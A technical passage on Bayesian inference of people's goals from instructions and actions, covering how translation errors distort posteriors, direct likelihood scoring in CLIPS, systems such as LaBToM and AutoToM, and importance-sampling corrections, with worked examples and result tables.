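A wrong translation of the instruction affects P(z | g), one factor in Bayes' rule. Translating the surroundings wrongly can distort the evidence from every action, because the planner uses the map and the rules to compute P(a | g).

Suppose the translator puts bronze 5 steps north of Alice instead of 5 steps south. She still walks 4 steps south, reaching silver after 3, and the costs, priors and β are the same as in the previous section.

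| Goal | Steps 1 to 3 | Step 4 | Whole walk | Posterior, wrong map | Posterior, right map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.10, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Silver | 0.71 each | 0.09 | 0.032 | 0.997 | 0.16 |
| Bronze | 0.10 each | 0.10 | 0.00009 | 0.002 | 0.84 |

The assistant is now almost certain of the wrong trophy. The probability of the walk given silver is 0.032, the same as on the right map, but the error has removed the only serious alternative. Silver is still a poor explanation of the walk, but normalising makes it nearly certain because the remaining explanations are worse.

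Keeping several maps helps in the same way as keeping several translations of an instruction. Alice's walk is 6.4 times as probable on the right map as on the wrong one. If the translator gives the right map a weight of 0.2 and the wrong one 0.8, using her walk to update the weights raises the right map's weight to 0.61 and gives bronze a probability of 0.52. With fixed weights, bronze would have a probability of only 0.17.

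The size of a translation error in the text is a poor guide to its effect on the goal probabilities. Placing gold 2 steps west instead of east leaves them unchanged, because the resulting layout is a mirror image of the correct one and Alice walks south. Translating her walk as 3 steps instead of 4 lowers the probability of bronze from 0.84 to 0.40. If the translator drops the "not" from the rule that a key must differ in colour from the door, the planner will repeat GPT-4's mistake with the yellow key every time.

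### Many sentences and shared mistakes

A scene description has many sentences, and the language model can mistranslate any of them. One of the key-and-door scenarios that Ying and colleagues wrote for NIPE has about a dozen. If the model has a 95% chance of translating each sentence correctly and the errors are independent, it translates all of a ten-sentence description correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With a 99% chance per sentence, this rises to about 90%.

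Images add more chances for error. LIRAS reads each frame one grid cell at a time, which reduced hallucinations, but Ying and colleagues still report some in its reading of images and its models of the world. If errors were independent, a model that read each cell with 99% accuracy would get an entire 10 by 10 grid right only 37% of the time.

Translation errors often aren't independent. If each of ten sentences has a 95% chance of being translated correctly, the chance that all ten are right could be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors ever occur in the same description, to 95%, if errors always occur together. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) found that errors clustered strongly by domain when language models translated puzzles into answer set programming, a logical notation for problems with constraints. The translations were faithful in six of seven domains, but fidelity collapsed in the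 seventh, which involved scheduling enough people to cover each shift or meet a similar total requirement. The average error rate would be too high for the first six domains and far too low for the seventh.

Clustered errors also limit what an assistant can learn by sampling more translations. If each translation has an independent 80% chance of being right, a majority vote of nine is right 98% of the time. But when the translator misunderstands a certain kind of sentence, all nine translations share the mistake, and the vote is no more accurate than a single translation.

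In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), a system called LaBToM translates sentences about what a player in the keys-and-gems grid believes. For "The player initially did not know if box 2 had a key", Gemini Flash 8B wrote the same faulty formula in all ten samples. The formula lacked a piece of required notation, an error that a grammar can catch. If the ten formulas had instead shared a wrong meaning, their agreement would have looked like confidence in the translation.

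The choice of formal language can prevent some shared mistakes. Ying and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B translate the same 125 sentences into two notations that can express the same meanings. The first has terms such as "believes" and "might", while the second writes everything as comparisons of probabilities. Using sequential Monte Carlo with a grammar, the model translated 91% of the sentences correctly into the first notation and 42% into the second.

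### Why running code can still have the wrong meaning

Both NIPE and LIRAS discard translations that fail to run. This removes broken code, but it makes the surviving translations more accurate only if wrong translations fail more often than right ones. The share of survivors with the right meaning is:

P(right | runs) = P(runs | right) × P(right) / P(runs)

Suppose 60% of the samples have the right meaning. If right and wrong samples are equally likely to run, discarding those that fail to run leaves the share at 60%. Discarding them can also lower the share, because code that leaves out a difficult condition is shorter and has fewer places for errors. If 70% of the right samples run and 90% of the wrong ones do, the share falls to 54%.

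For this reason, *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), a paper on translating logic puzzles for a solver, reports two figures, the share of programs that run and the share of those that give the right answer. The gap between running and being correct can also be large for probabilistic programs. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, asked nine language models to write programs from neutral descriptions of a dataset. Depending on the model, between 15% and 47% of the programs that ran were statistically wrong, for example because they gave extreme values far too low a probability. Ordinary software tests, which checked that a program ran and returned finite numbers of the right shape, caught none of them.

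Passing tests can also make models less likely to fix a faulty program. Xu and colleagues gave models faulty programs whose errors weren't visible in the code. The models fixed 36% of them after being told only that something might be wrong, and 27% after being told that all tests had passed.

Another approach is to train a model to judge whether a translation preserves meaning. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used a solver to label translations as equivalent or not to a reference, then trained a verifier that works without a reference. Given an equivalent and a non-equivalent translation, the verifier scores the equivalent one higher about 96% of the time. This is a much better filter than running the code, but when an instruction is ambiguous, the reference captures only one of its legitimate meanings.

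### Warning signs

An assistant usually can't compare its translation with a correct one, but the inference often shows signs of a wrong translation. The most useful sign is an action that is improbable under every goal. On the wrong map, Alice's fourth step has a probability of 0.09 for silver, 0.10 for bronze and 0.06 for gold, all below the 0.2 it would have if she chose at random among her five available actions. On the right map, the same step has a probability of 0.71 for bronze. When a step is less probable under every goal than under random choice, the assistant should suspect the map, the rules or the list of goals.

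Normalising removes this sign from the posterior, so the assistant has to record the probabilities before that step. It should also check each of Alice's moves separately, because her first three fit silver well enough to offset the poor fit of the fourth. The whole walk is still about three times as probable on the wrong map as under random choice.

A low rationality parameter can hide the problem too. At β = 0.2 on the wrong map, the fourth step has a probability of 0.18 if the goal is silver and 0.22 if it is bronze, so the step doesn't look unusual. An assistant that infers β from behaviour may therefore conclude that Alice is careless when the map is wrong. If the inferred β falls sharply for a person who had been acting efficiently, a translation error is another possible explanation.

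Statisticians use a similar test, the posterior predictive check, which simulates data from a fitted model and looks for ways in which the real data are unusual by comparison. Xu and colleagues planted errors in programs to create 200 test cases, all of which still ran. Predictive checks combined with tests of whether the inference had worked caught 62% of the errors without a correct program for comparison, and wrongly flagged 2% of correct programs. The checks missed errors that didn't affect the statistics being tracked, and models so vague that almost any data would fit. The percentages don't transfer to goal inference, because these were statistical models rather than models of people, but the checks would probably miss the same kinds of error there. Gold's harmless move from east to west is one example, since both maps predict Alice's walk equally well.

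The assistant can make the same comparison for instructions. Before the person speaks, their movements imply a probability of 0.85 that they want key 2 and 0.15 that they want key 1. A translation that favours key 1 is therefore surprising, and the assistant can sample more translations or ask a question before accepting it.

Disagreement between samples can also signal a problem, but only if it changes the goal probabilities. The two keys lead to very different posteriors, since one gives A a probability of 0.67 and the other gives B 0.94. By contrast, LaBToM's translator split "The player initially expected to find a key in box 3" between "believes" (32%) and "believes it is likely" (67%). LaBToM counts the first as true if the player's probability is at least 0.75 and the second if it is at least 0.70, so the choice rarely matters.

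A sudden reversal in the goal probabilities suggests a wrong translation mainly when the translation causes it and later actions undo it. For example, with an error rate of 0.1, the probability of B falls from 0.8 to 0.36 when the person speaks, then rises to 0.74 after their next few steps. This suggests that the translation was wrong, since the actions before and after it agree with each other. But Alice's fourth step also reverses the ranking, even on the correct map, because she walks past silver.

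Telling the translator which observation doesn't fit may help it correct the mistake. Xu and colleagues tested several kinds of feedback on faulty programs that models had written from scratch. Describing the misfit led to a successful repair 84% of the time for the more capable models, compared with 71% for a review by another language model and 46% for simply asking for a corrected version. For Alice, the equivalent feedback would be that no trophy on the map explains her fourth step south.

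### Experiments with correct translations

One could measure these effects directly by running the same inference with the translator's output and then with correct translations, or by planting known errors and recording how the posterior changes. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on goal probabilities. The LIRAS experiments don't measure these effects either, because their ablation kept the translation and removed the inference program. The figures for the keys and trophies in this section are therefore derived from the invented weights and the simple planner, not measured.

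The closest evidence comes from LaBToM, which infers a player's goals and beliefs together and then scores sentences about the beliefs. Ying and colleagues compared these scores with people's ratings, using both the system's own translations and ones written by hand.

| Sentences about | Correlation, system's translations | Correlation, correct translations |
|---|---|---|
| Current beliefs | 0.78 | 0.81 |
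| Initial beliefs | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| All | 0.76 | 0.81 |

With 9% of the translations wrong, the overall loss was modest. It was larger for initial beliefs, possibly because the system rewrote those sentences from the past tense to the present before translating them, which gave it two chances to make a mistake.

These translations only supplied the sentence to be scored, after the system had inferred the player's goals and beliefs from a correct description of the grid. A mistake could therefore spoil only that sentence's score. In goal inference, a wrong map or rule affects every goal, so the error could be much larger. LaBToM also used only the top-weighted translation of each sentence. Ying and colleagues left the use of the full set of translations for ambiguous sentences to future work.

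## Scoring the instruction directly instead of translating it

Direct likelihood scoring lets an assistant use an instruction as evidence without first choosing a translation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their version cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS).

### From a goal to an utterance

CLIPS relies on a model of how a person arrives at an instruction:

1. The person has a goal, such as getting gem B.
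2. They make a joint plan, which covers both their own actions and the assistant's.
3. They choose a few of the planned actions to mention. These make up the command.
4. They put the command into words.

A planner produces the joint plan. It estimates the cost of reaching the goal after each possible action, and the Boltzmann model turns these costs into probabilities. The person and the assistant take turns, so the planner doesn't have to consider every pair of simultaneous actions. Assuming a joint plan also avoids an infinite regress in which the person reasons about what the assistant believes about the person's beliefs, and so on.

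To form a command, a program follows the plan forward and keeps only the salient actions, meaning the ones worth mentioning. In the keys-and-gems grid, these are picking up a key, handing one over and unlocking a door, but not walking. The program then selects up to three of them at random. A command to hand over a red key looks like this:

`(handover you me ?key1) where (iscolor ?key1 red)`

Here `?key1` is a variable that can stand for any key. CLIPS replaces the names of specific objects with variables before scoring, so a plan that needs key 1 and a plan that needs key 2 give the same command if both keys are red. This lets CLIPS represent a speaker who has a particular key in mind but says only "the red key".

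Only the fourth step uses the language model. Its prompt contains examples of commands paired with natural requests, such as "Hand me the blue key", followed by the command to be scored. The model assigns a probability to each token in what the person said, rather than generating a request of its own. The product of these probabilities is the utterance likelihood, L(u | c), for command c.

### Adding up the possible commands

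The assistant hears the words but doesn't know which command the person had in mind. It therefore adds up the utterance likelihoods of all the commands that could come from a plan π, weighting each by the probability of choosing that command:

P(u | π) = Σ L(u | c) × P(c | π)

In the two-red-key example, the plans for gems A, B and C all need one red key from the assistant. If handing it over is the only salient action, all three plans lead to the same command, so "get me the red key" is equally likely under each. The instruction therefore doesn't change the goal posterior inferred from the person's movements, which is 0.8 for B and 0.1 each for A and C.

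The words become informative when the plans differ. Suppose gem A is also behind a blue door, so a person who wants A needs both a red key and a blue key. They could ask for the red key, the blue key or both, and the model assigns these requests equal probability. The following utterance likelihoods are invented.

| Command | Likelihood of "get me the red key" | Probability of the command if A | If B | If C |
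|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a red key | 0.02 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hand over a blue key | 0.0001 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand over both | 0.002 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The words are almost three times as likely if the person wants B or C as they are if the person wants A. The assistant combines them with the person's actions by updating the weight of each goal:

new weight of g ∝ old weight of g × P(u | π) × P(a | π)

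If the movements have the same probabilities as before, the posterior is 0.04 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.11 for C. At steps where the person is silent, the assistant updates only on the action.

A short request can still be consistent with a goal that needs more help than the person asked for. In one test problem, the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS infers this and picks up both.

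The calculation also has to allow for people who delegate more work than the lowest-cost plan would. In the grid, CLIPS pairs each goal with four possible sets of action costs. In some of these, the person's own actions cost twice as much as the assistant's, which makes it reasonable for them to ask for a key they could have fetched themselves. Four gems and four sets of costs give 16 combinations, few enough for exact inference.

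### Whose actions count as evidence

The joint plan also covers the assistant's own actions, but the assistant must not treat these as evidence. Suppose the person is equally likely to want any of four gems. One is in the open, and the person needs help to reach the other three. If the person wants the open gem, the plan has the assistant wait with probability 0.8 at each step. If they want one of the others, the probability is 0.2.

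The assistant hasn't decided what to do, so it stands still for three steps. If it counted this as evidence, the open gem would become 64 times as probable as each of the others, with a posterior of 0.96. The assistant would then keep standing still, which would make it even more certain. Its waiting reflects only its own indecision, so CLIPS leaves the assistant's actions out of the likelihood but still tracks how they change the world.

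An outside observer of a well-coordinated team, by contrast, can treat both members' actions as evidence of their shared goal. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), the forerunner of CLIPS, studied this case. It used GPT-3 Curie, an early OpenAI model, to score the instruction, and counted both the human's and the robot's actions as evidence.

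The earlier work used a simpler model of speech. It assumed that the person would mention all the salient actions the robot had to perform in the best plan, so there was only one command to score for each goal. It also treated the decision to speak as evidence. The person would make a request with probability 0.95 if the plan contained something to ask for and 0.05 if it didn't. Any request therefore favored a gem that the person needed help to reach over one they could reach alone by 19 to 1.

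The researchers created 20 animated scenarios and recruited 120 participants, half of whom saw the instructions. The model's goal probabilities correlated with the participants' average judgements at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. The next table gives the average probability assigned to the true goal.

| | Before anyone moves | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
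| Model, with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| People, without instructions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, without instructions | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction mainly helped identify the goal earlier. It more than doubled the probability assigned to the true goal at the start, but made almost no difference once the person's actions had revealed the goal. This helps an assistant more than an observer, because an assistant has to start helping well before the person finishes.

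Ying and colleagues noticed that small departures from efficient behaviour, such as the human standing idle for a few extra steps, could distort the inferences. CLIPS is less sensitive to such departures because it infers the rationality parameter and allows for several sets of costs. Its random selection of actions also accounts for people who mention only part of what they need.

### Acting before the goal is certain

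Once CLIPS has a goal posterior, it chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

best action = the a that minimises Σ P(g | u, a_h) × Q(s, a, g)

a_h stands for the person's actions so far, and Q(s, a, g) is the estimated cost of reaching goal g if the assistant takes action a in situation s. CLIPS also averages over different sets of action costs, which the formula leaves out.

The example with the two red doors shows why this differs from helping with the most likely goal. The person probably wants the blue gem, but could want the green one. Door 2 is on the most efficient route to the blue gem, but opening it would make the green gem unreachable, whereas door 3 leads to both.

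Suppose there is a 2/3 probability that the person wants the blue gem and a 1/3 probability that they want the green one. The blue gem takes 10 steps to reach through door 2 or 12 through door 3. The green gem takes 12 steps through door 3 and can't be reached through door 2, a failure that counts as 100 steps. The expected number of steps is 40 for door 2 and 12 for door 3, so CLIPS opens door 3. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead had the assistant draw one goal at random from the posterior and plan for it, the assistant opened door 2 about 66% of the time.

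Minimising expected cost isn't always better than the random method. In the one grid problem where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal, it confidently did the wrong thing, whereas the random method sometimes helped. The person's actions in that problem were inefficient for their true goal, so the planner's likelihoods were misleading.

The formula also gives the assistant no reason to ask a question. Each Q value is calculated for a known goal, which in effect assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. Under that assumption, spending a step on gathering information is never worthwhile.

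### Results in the grid and the household

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the grid and 25 in VirtualHome, a household simulator. Each grid problem had four possible goals and one instruction. Each household problem had six to twelve possible goals, such as setting a table for three, and ten of these problems included more than one instruction. The researchers wrote the instructions and deliberately left many of them ambiguous or incomplete.

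For the grid, 100 people each judged 15 problems, choosing the gems the person being helped might want and the keys or doors the assistant should deal with. Each problem received 50 sets of judgements. The table below compares these judgements with CLIPS and with versions of CLIPS that use only the words or only the actions. "Correct help" is the share of the chosen keys, doors or household items that were right.

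| System | True goal, grid | Correct help, grid | True goal, household | Correct help, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, words and actions | 0.74 | 97% | 0.63 | 87% |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.37 | 59% |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 0.25 | 61% |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | not tested | not tested |

The actions alone added little in the grid, since guessing among four gems would already give the true goal a probability of 0.25. But adding the actions to the words raised the probability from 0.55 to 0.74. The actions could show which of several red keys a person was heading towards, even when they didn't rule out enough gems to be useful alone. No system could reach 1, because some problems didn't contain enough information to identify the goal.

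CLIPS's goal probabilities correlated with people's judgements at 0.93, compared with 0.74 for words only and 0.15 for actions only. The household results were not compared with people's judgements.

Another comparison, the "literal listener", separates the language model's contribution from the planner's. A language model scored the instruction against every command possible in the current situation, ignoring the person's goals and plans, and the assistant carried out a command sampled from the results. Its help in the grid was correct only 58% to 65% of the time, depending on how it chose among objects that fit the command. Scoring the words was therefore not enough without a model of the person's plans.

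The size of CLIPS's advantage depends on when the assistant stops learning. In the main tests, the assistant fixed its goal posterior after hearing the instruction and then acted. When it could keep updating as the person moved, the actions-only version's rate of correct help rose from 43% to 88% in the grid and from 61% to 84% in the household. CLIPS reached 100% and 90%. As in the 2023 study, much of the instruction's value came from providing information early.

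The tests favoured CLIPS in one respect, because the assistant was helping a simulated person who generally followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. Real people may divide the work differently, change their minds or give instructions that don't correspond to any efficient plan. The human judges in the study evaluated scenarios but never worked with the assistant.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the November 2023 preview of GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could process images. They gave it the same rules as the human judges and the last frame of each grid animation. Its score for the true goal was 0.29, close to guessing, and its goal choices correlated with people's judgements at only 0.10. It often misread the picture, inventing labels or missing which gems were behind which doors, although it understood that keys open doors of the same colour. The result is now mainly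 of historical interest, and even at the time it tested reading a grid from an image more than inferring goals.

### The number of commands

Scoring every possible command becomes expensive as plans get longer. If a plan has ten salient actions and a command can mention up to three, the number of possible commands is:

10 + 45 + 120 = 175

The three terms count the commands with one, two and three actions. With 20 salient actions, the total is 1,350. The assistant repeats this for every hypothesised plan, so 16 plans with ten salient actions each would produce up to 2,800 commands.

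CLIPS reduces the number of commands by merging those that become identical once variables replace the object names. It also discards commands that people are unlikely to give, such as ones in which the speaker does everything. It then sends the remaining commands to the language model in a single batch.

Discarding commands saves computation but can remove the one the person meant. In the household tests, CLIPS left out every command that mentioned an action by the speaker, because the test set contained no such instructions. The model would therefore have no command matching "I'll get the plates, you get the forks." The researchers also chose the salient actions in each domain by hand, so a new domain would need its own list.

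They suggest having a language model propose likely commands and using sequential Monte Carlo to concentrate the computation on the best ones. The scoring method would then use translation to search for commands, while the utterance likelihood would still determine each command's weight.

### How wording and length affect the scores

A longer sentence has a lower probability because the model multiplies more token probabilities together. Length alone doesn't affect the posterior, since the assistant scores the same sentence under every command and only the ratios between those scores matter. An unusual phrase also cancels out if it is equally improbable under every command.

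Small differences in probability that have nothing to do with the goal can distort the scores. Suppose a request contains 12 tokens of polite padding, and the model makes each one 10% more probable under one command than under another. Together, these differences favour the first command by 3.1 to 1, even though the padding contains no information about the goal. The wording of the command and the choice of examples in the prompt could have similar effects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't report any tests of how their scores change with phrasing or length, so the size of the problem in CLIPS is unknown.

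The language model's training also affects the scores. A base model is trained only to predict text, while most commercial models are trained further to follow instructions or match human preferences. This further training can make a model put most of its probability on one phrasing. If that phrasing is "Can you pass me the red key?", the model may give "get me the red key" a tiny probability even under the correct command. Comparing commands then depends on differences between very small probabilities, and these differences may be mostly noise.

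CLIPS therefore used base models with more diffuse probabilities, the 6.7-billion-parameter Curie in the grid and davinci-002 in the household. Both were old or small by the standards of 2024. The literal listener had many more commands to distinguish, so it used sharper probabilities, from a fine-tuned model in the grid and from davinci-002 at a lower temperature in the household. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens. How much an instruction changes the goal posterior thus depends partly on the designer's choice of model and temperature, and a designer would need to check that effect against real instructions.

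### Access to the probabilities

Scoring also depends on what a model's provider makes available. The assistant needs the probability of a sentence the person wrote, so a service that gives probabilities only for the model's own output isn't enough. A designer who runs an open model on their own computer can always get these probabilities.

Access to commercial models has been less dependable. OpenAI had withdrawn Curie by January 2024, so nobody can reproduce the grid results exactly, although the researchers expected davinci-002 to give similar ones. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) noted in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* that most model providers' interfaces didn't supply token probabilities, though this may have changed since early 2025.

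The model can also be asked for a likelihood in words. Kim and colleagues had models choose from six options, ranging from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)", and converted the choice into a number. They found that this gave better and more stable results than token probabilities, but they don't give figures for the comparison. The coarse scale limits how much one observation can affect the inference. If the top option is worth 0.9 and the bottom one 0.05, no single action or utterance can favour one hypothesis over another by more than 18 to 1. This protects against extreme scores but also weakens decisive evidence.

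### Likelihoods without a planner

A language model that can supply likelihoods can also estimate how likely an action is given a goal, which CLIPS does with a planner. The assistant then doesn't need a formal description of the world, so the method can work on ordinary stories and household scenes.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole procedure. A language model reads the story, proposes a few possible goals and beliefs, and estimates each probability that Bayes' rule needs. For a person searching a kitchen, one of these is the probability that they would open the microwave if they wanted salmon and believed it was inside. A program then multiplies the estimates and sums the results over the possible values of the variables the question isn't about. The system treats an utterance the same way as an action.

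AutoToM also decides how complicated its model of the person should be. It starts with the latest action and as few mental states as possible, then scores the model:

U = −H − 0.02 × n

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0.693 when two answers are equally likely, and n is the number of unobserved mental variables. If U is below −0.693, the system adds another variable or an earlier action.

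In one story, a florist is making a bouquet from roses that a monkey has secretly damaged. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The initial model includes what she saw and believes but leaves out what she is doing, so it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. U is −0.733, just below the threshold. Adding her goal and her action raises the probability that she believes the roses are fresh to 0.97, because she wouldn't knowingly put damaged roses in a bouquet. U rises to −0.195, and the system answers.

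This rule depends on how confident the language model's estimates are, regardless of their accuracy. If the first estimates are confidently wrong, the system stops without using the earlier actions that might have corrected them.

The researchers tested AutoToM, with GPT-4o as its language model, on five sets of questions about people's mental states. The table shows the percentage of correct answers overall and on the two sets that ask about goals. MMToM-QA is about a person searching a home for an object, and MuMA-ToM is about people who interact and sometimes talk.

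| Questions | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|
| All five sets | 63.4% | 80.9% |
| Goals in MMToM-QA | 32.3% | 62.3% |
| Goals in MuMA-ToM | 57.0% | 77.0% |

The improvement on goals is large, but MMToM-QA questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o did worse than guessing, and AutoToM did only moderately better than guessing. AutoToM scored 88.7% on the belief questions in the same set.

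Including every action from the start lowered AutoToM's overall accuracy to 78.0%. With correct likelihoods, extra evidence should improve the answers on average, so this drop suggests that the language model's errors build up as it makes more estimates. Zhang and colleagues also report inaccurate likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar. The full method needed about 30 language model calls per question, which would be slow for an assistant that has to respond while someone is moving.

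Thought-tracing, developed by Kim and colleagues, is looser. A language model writes four hypotheses about what a person is thinking and revises them after each event. It then rates how well each one explains the person's latest action. The method is modelled on sequential Monte Carlo, but it doesn't calculate the full weights that a proper posterior would require. The final output is a written summary of the person's thoughts, which a language model can use to answer questions.

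Thought-tracing helped models answer questions about beliefs but not about goals. On 200 questions from MMToM-QA, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 59.8% on belief questions and fell from 42.9% to 27.6% on goal questions. Reported accuracy on goal questions also fell for the other three models tested. Asking the models to reason step by step after reading the summary raised their goal scores, but all four stayed below 50%.

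Many of the errors arose because the models tended to suggest that a person was looking for an object they had repeatedly come across and left where it was. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made the same mistake when Alice walked past the silver trophy. Weighting the four hypotheses can't correct this mistake if none of them is that the person wants something else.

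## Choosing between translation and scoring, and combining them

A translator estimates how probable a meaning is given the words, and direct scoring estimates how probable the words are given a meaning. Bayes' rule links the two:

q(z|u) ∝ L(u|z) × r(z)

Here r(z) is the translator's own prior, the probability it would give each translation before reading the instruction. Language models satisfy this equation only roughly, because the two probabilities come from separate prompts with different examples and need not be consistent. The equation still shows what goes wrong when an assistant uses q(z|u) in place of L(u|z).

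### The translator's prior

In the example of the two red keys, the translator gave key 1 a probability of 0.8 and key 2 a probability of 0.2. Treating those numbers as likelihoods gave gem B a probability of 0.55, which is correct only if r(z) is the same for both keys. But "get me the red key" fits both keys equally well, so the preference for key 1 probably comes from something other than the instruction's meaning. Key 1 might come first in the list of objects, or the examples in the prompt might use it more often. The AmP study showed how strongly such examples can affect a model's output.

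If the preference comes entirely from r(z), the two likelihoods are equal and the words support all three gems equally. The words then leave the goal posterior inferred from the person's movements unchanged, with B at 0.80. Direct scoring gives the same result when all three plans lead to the same command.

The next table keeps the translator's output at 0.8 and 0.2 and varies only its prior. Dividing q(z|u) by r(z) gives the relative likelihoods.

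| Translator's prior for key 1 | Likelihood ratio, key 1 to key 2 | Posterior for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 to 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.67 | 2 to 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 1 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 4 to 9 | 0.87 |

In the last row, the instruction lowered the probability of key 1 from 0.9 to 0.8. The instruction is therefore evidence for key 2, even though the translator still outputs key 1 more often.

The translator's prior can also repeat information that the assistant already has. Suppose key 1 is nearer, so the assistant's goal prior gives a probability of 0.8 that the person needs it. If the translator's prompt includes the map, the translator may write key 1 in 80% of its samples for the same reason. Multiplying the two distributions counts the key's distance twice and gives key 1 odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, even though the instruction added no information.

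A designer can estimate r(z) by giving the translator the same prompt with an uninformative instruction, such as "get me something", and counting how often it writes each translation. If it writes key 1 in 80% of those samples too, the real instruction contained no evidence about the keys. The estimate is rough because a vague request may change the output in other ways, and rare translations need many samples.

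### Sampling translations and correcting their weights

An assistant doesn't need to know r(z) if it uses the translator only to suggest translations and then weighs them by their likelihoods. It draws n translations from q(z|u) and calculates the support that the words give each goal:

support for g = (1/n) Σ L(u|zᵢ) × P(zᵢ|g) / q(zᵢ|u)

This is importance sampling, a standard way to calculate an average under one distribution using samples from another. If the model writes a translation four times as often, each sample of it gets a quarter of the weight, so the translator's bias toward some translations cancels out. The assistant then multiplies each goal's support by P(g) and P(a|g) and normalises as before.

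Suppose eight of ten samples are key 1 and two are key 2, and the instruction has a likelihood of 0.02 under each.

| Translation | Samples | L(u\|z) | q(z\|u) | Weight per sample | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| key 1 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| key 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The totals are equal, so B returns to 0.80. With only ten samples, chance affects the result. A split of nine to one would give B 0.67, and a split of seven to three would give it 0.85.

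The assistant can remove this noise by keeping one copy of each distinct meaning and summing L(u|z) × P(z|g) over them, without dividing by anything. It then doesn't need q(z|u), which helps with commercial models that return only text. The sum leaves out any translation the model never wrote, but so does the sampled version.

If the assistant keeps the division by q and has grouped formulas that express the same meaning, it has to divide by their combined probability. If it uses SMC to keep the formulas valid, the frequencies of the finished translations no longer match q(z|u), so it also has to multiply by each particle's weight.

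### Translations that the model never writes

Importance sampling works only if the translator has a reasonable chance of writing every translation that matters. If the translator writes key 2 with probability 0.2, key 2 is missing from ten samples about 11% of the time, and B then gets a probability of zero. If the translator writes key 2 with probability 0.01, it is missing about 90% of the time.

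The remaining runs, which do include key 2, aren't accurate either. If key 2 is sampled once, that sample has a weight of 2, compared with about 0.02 for each sample of key 1, and B gets 0.93 instead of 0.80. The support estimates are right on average over many runs, but an assistant responding to one instruction has only one run. In the runs without key 2, all ten samples have the same weight, so the weights don't show that anything is missing.

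The usual remedy is to add a second source of candidates. If half of the draws came from the translator and half from a random choice between the two red keys, key 2's probability would rise from 0.01 to 0.255, and ten samples would miss it only 5% of the time. The planner is a better second source. The assistant can add the key that each plan requires to the list, as CLIPS does when it derives commands from plans. Every goal the assistant is considering then has at least one translation that could support it.

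### Rescoring candidates with a speaker model

Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, built a version of this combination before large language models. They trained one neural network, the listener, to turn directions into actions, and another, the speaker, to turn actions into directions. Given a set of directions, the listener proposed 40 action sequences. For each sequence, the speaker calculated how likely a person with that sequence in mind would be to give those directions.

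One instruction was to walk along the blue carpet and pass two objects. The listener alone walked too far, to a position that also satisfied the instruction. The combined system stopped earlier, because someone describing the longer route would more likely have said to go to the sofa.

In the notation used here, the combined system picked the candidate with the highest value of:

L(u|z)^λ × q(z|u)^(1−λ)

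Fried and colleagues chose λ, a number between 0 and 1, by tuning it for accuracy on separate data. If the two models satisfied Bayes' rule exactly, the score would be proportional to L(u|z) × r(z)^(1−λ). The likelihood would count once, and λ would set how much of the listener's prior remained. Keeping some of that prior is reasonable when choosing a single answer with no other prior available, but an assistant with its own goal prior has less reason to keep it. Fried and colleagues also included the listener's probability because a speaker model's scores may be poorly calibrated for action sequences unlike those in its training data, and the listener's probability guards against odd candidates that happen to score well.

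On a navigation task, rescoring raised accuracy from 68.4% to 71.6% for single sentences and from 24.8% to 34.1% for complete routes, where early mistakes compound. On three tasks about rearranging objects, the gains were 2.3, 1.8 and 0 percentage points. Each system combined several networks, so the researchers also checked whether the improvement came merely from using more of them. Ten listeners with ten speakers outperformed 20 listeners by 0.5 to 3.1 points on all four tasks in that comparison.

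Similar combinations were later suggested for the two main goal inference systems, from opposite starting points. Ying and colleagues proposed adding a model of the speaker to their system, NIPE, with language models supplying the likelihoods, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed adding suggested commands to theirs, CLIPS. No published goal inference system appears to sample translations of an instruction and weight them by the formula above.

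### Proposing goals

A language model can also suggest candidate goals. Zhi-Xuan, Lunis and colleagues tested this in *Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023). They placed language models inside an inverse planning system and found them usefully informative, compared with a structural baseline prior, both as priors over goals and as sources of candidates. An assistant can then use the model's background knowledge once, in the prior P(g), instead of letting it enter unnoticed through the translator.

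*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* shows what planning adds to the suggestions. Participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed which English word they were spelling. Depending on the blocks, 145 to 807 words were possible. The system suggested words by completing the letters stacked so far, using a small statistical model of letter sequences rather than a large language model. It then simulated a plan for each suggested word and weighted the word by how well the plan explained the actions, divided by the probability of suggesting that word.

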